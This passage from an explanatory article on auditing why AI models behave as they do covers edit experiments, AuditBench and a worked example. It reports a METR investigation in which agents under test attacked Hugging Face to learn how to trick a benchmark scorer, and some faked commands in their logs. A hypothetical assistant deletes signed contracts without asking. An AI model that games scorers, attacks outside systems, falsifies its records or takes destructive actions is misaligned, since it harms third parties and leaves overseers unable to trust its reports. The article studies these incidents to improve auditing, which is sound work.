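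Karvonen and colleagues say that tools of this kind gave "clear uplift" in earlier games. AuditBench supports this for some models, but its average gains were modest and sometimes negative. The best tool overall tried many inputs instead of reading activations. A helper model wrote varied openings for a text, the model under study continued them, and the agent using this tool succeeded in 58.0 percent of runs.

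Karvonen and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to where the cause lies. Narrow training can leave a concept active in the model even when nothing in the prompt relates to it. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. In the Twitch case, the cause was already in the prompt. The auditor would have learned nothing new from a tool that displayed "xqc", because she needed to know whether that default value had produced the choice of channel.

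The tasks also differed, because the agent in AuditBench had to discover an unknown behaviour and could question the model about whatever a tool displayed, while Opus had to predict the effect of an edit without running anything. A tool could therefore help an auditor decide where to look without helping to predict what an edit will do. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours from narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely, so success in a game may overstate how well the tools would work on an ordinary model.

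### Where experiments go wrong

An experiment can mislead an auditor if the edit changes more than she intended. Rewriting a long prompt to remove one fact can easily alter its tone, length or other facts. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, a model that checked the edits without knowing their results flagged about one in ten for changing several things at once. An auditor can reduce this risk by comparing the two versions line by line. She can also add a control edit, which changes the wording about as much but keeps the suspected driver.

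A result may also depend on how someone carried out the edit, since an instruction such as "change the athlete to a musician" allows many versions. When a second agent redid the edits to Gemma's prompts from their descriptions, 1,433 of 1,637 claims (about 88 percent) held up. The rest may have failed because small changes in wording shifted the outputs. An auditor who finds a large effect should try two or three versions of the same edit before reporting it.

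An auditor who removes one input at a time can miss a driver if another input has the same effect, as in the pharmacy example. Testing every pair soon requires many runs. With 15 candidates, the 105 pairs would take 3,150 runs at 30 runs each. Removing half the candidates together takes fewer runs. If the behaviour stops, the auditor can put them back one by one to find which of them restore it.

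Auditors outside the company can't see or edit a hidden system prompt, and the company may change it between batches of runs. If an auditor runs her original prompt on Monday and the edited one on Tuesday, she may measure the company's change instead of her own. Alternating runs of the two versions largely solves this, because any change in the hidden prompt then affects both. It still doesn't show how the hidden prompt contributed to the output.

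Agents are harder to test than chatbots because an agent's early actions determine what it reads later. An auditor can measure an item's immediate effect by restoring the record up to a certain step, editing the item, and seeing what the agent does next. She can measure its total effect, including any change in the steps the agent takes, by editing the item and running the whole task from the beginning. The two effects can differ. For example, an agent might ignore a misleading email at the next step but open a harmful file ten steps later because of it. Running the whole task again requires the websites, files and other programs to respond as they did originally, and often they won't.

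### An incident that investigators could not rerun

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports what outside researchers learned during six days at OpenAI. It concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it, and less to steal the answers.

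The evidence comes from the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 transcripts that include their reasoning text. To study motives, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol tag the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for a solution to their task or for records of other attempts. An agent could receive several tags, so these figures show how often each reason came up, not which mattered most. METR also notes that many agents were already confident their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution.

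METR acknowledges that its researchers didn't have time to check the tags carefully and that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The conclusion also relies on reasoning text, which can leave out inputs that drove the output. The scorer is a plausible motive because many agents mentioned it while deciding what to do. But METR did not show by experiment that the agents would have stayed out of the attack if they had already known how the scorer worked.

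An experiment could have tested one possible driver of the attack. The agents had read a paper about the benchmark, and many came to believe that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. According to METR, OpenAI's version made no such check. An auditor could remove the paper, or add a sentence explaining how the scorer works, and count how many agents still join an attack in a sealed copy of the environment. METR couldn't do this because it had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed to researchers after the incident. Even with the model, a full rerun would have needed hundreds of agents reading one another's messages.

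The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them. Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, agents had faked some of the recorded commands or their results. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

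### A worked audit

METR's difficulties indicate which records an auditor needs. Suppose a company's office assistant was told to "clean up the project drive" and deleted a folder of signed contracts. The folder was called "Old", and a note inside it said that it held superseded drafts. The system prompt told the assistant to finish tasks without asking for confirmation. The auditor begins by securing these records:

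| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and surrounding software | A newer version may behave differently on the same input |
| Everything the model received at each step, including system messages | The user may never have seen the driver |
| Every tool call and its raw result, logged where the agent can't alter them | An agent may be able to change its own log |
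| Copies of the files and web pages the agent could read | The originals may have changed since |
| Messages from other agents | These are inputs too |
| The time of each action, with resets and gaps marked | She has to know what the agent had read before it acted |
| The full reasoning text | It suggests drivers to test |
| Continued access to the same model | Without it she can't run any experiment |

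If she also wants to know how the assistant came to behave this way, she will need records of its training. The Decoder reports that METR wants incident investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

The auditor restores a copy of the drive on an isolated machine and replays the record up to the point where the assistant chose what to delete. She decides in advance to record whether it deletes the folder called "Old", even if she has renamed it. Then she lets the assistant continue from that point 30 times, and it deletes the folder in 24 runs. If it had deleted the folder in only one run, chance would have been a large part of the explanation, and she would need far more runs to learn anything about the other causes.

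Before testing anything, she lists the possible drivers. She includes the dull ones, such as file names and default settings, because people tend to name whatever is rare, recent or against the rules. She can ask a strong model for another ten suggestions. She then tests the edits, alternating them with the original. The results here are invented:

| Edit | Runs in which the assistant deleted the folder |
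|---|---|
| None | 24 of 30 |
| Request reworded with the same meaning | 23 of 30 |
| Folder renamed "Contracts" | 22 of 30 |
| Note changed to say "signed copies" | 21 of 30 |
| Folder renamed and note changed | 2 of 30 |
| Line about not asking for confirmation removed | 8 of 30 |

Renaming the folder or changing the note alone made no clear difference, but doing both almost stopped the deletions. Either the name or the note was apparently enough to make the folder look disposable. Removing the line about confirmation lowered the deletion rate from 80 to 27 percent, so that line also drove the deletions.

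The auditor has now picked the largest differences from several, and some of each difference may be luck. She therefore repeats the important comparisons with new runs. The standard error of the difference between two rates, with n runs of each version, is:

*standard error = √( (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n )*

For the line about confirmation, p₁ is 0.80 and p₂ is 0.27, so 30 runs of each give a standard error of about 11 points. This is small compared with the effect of 53 points, so another 30 runs of each are enough. To detect a fall from 50 to 30 percent with 80 percent reliability, the auditor would need about 90 runs of each. She also reruns the whole task with the line removed, in case the assistant reaches the same folder by another route.

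Her report gives the wording of every edit, the number of runs and the rate for each, including the edits that changed nothing. She states that either the folder's name or the note was enough on its own, so that the company doesn't fix one and leave the other. She also lists the inputs she did not test. The company can keep the restored drive and the edited versions as a test to rerun whenever it changes the model or system prompt.
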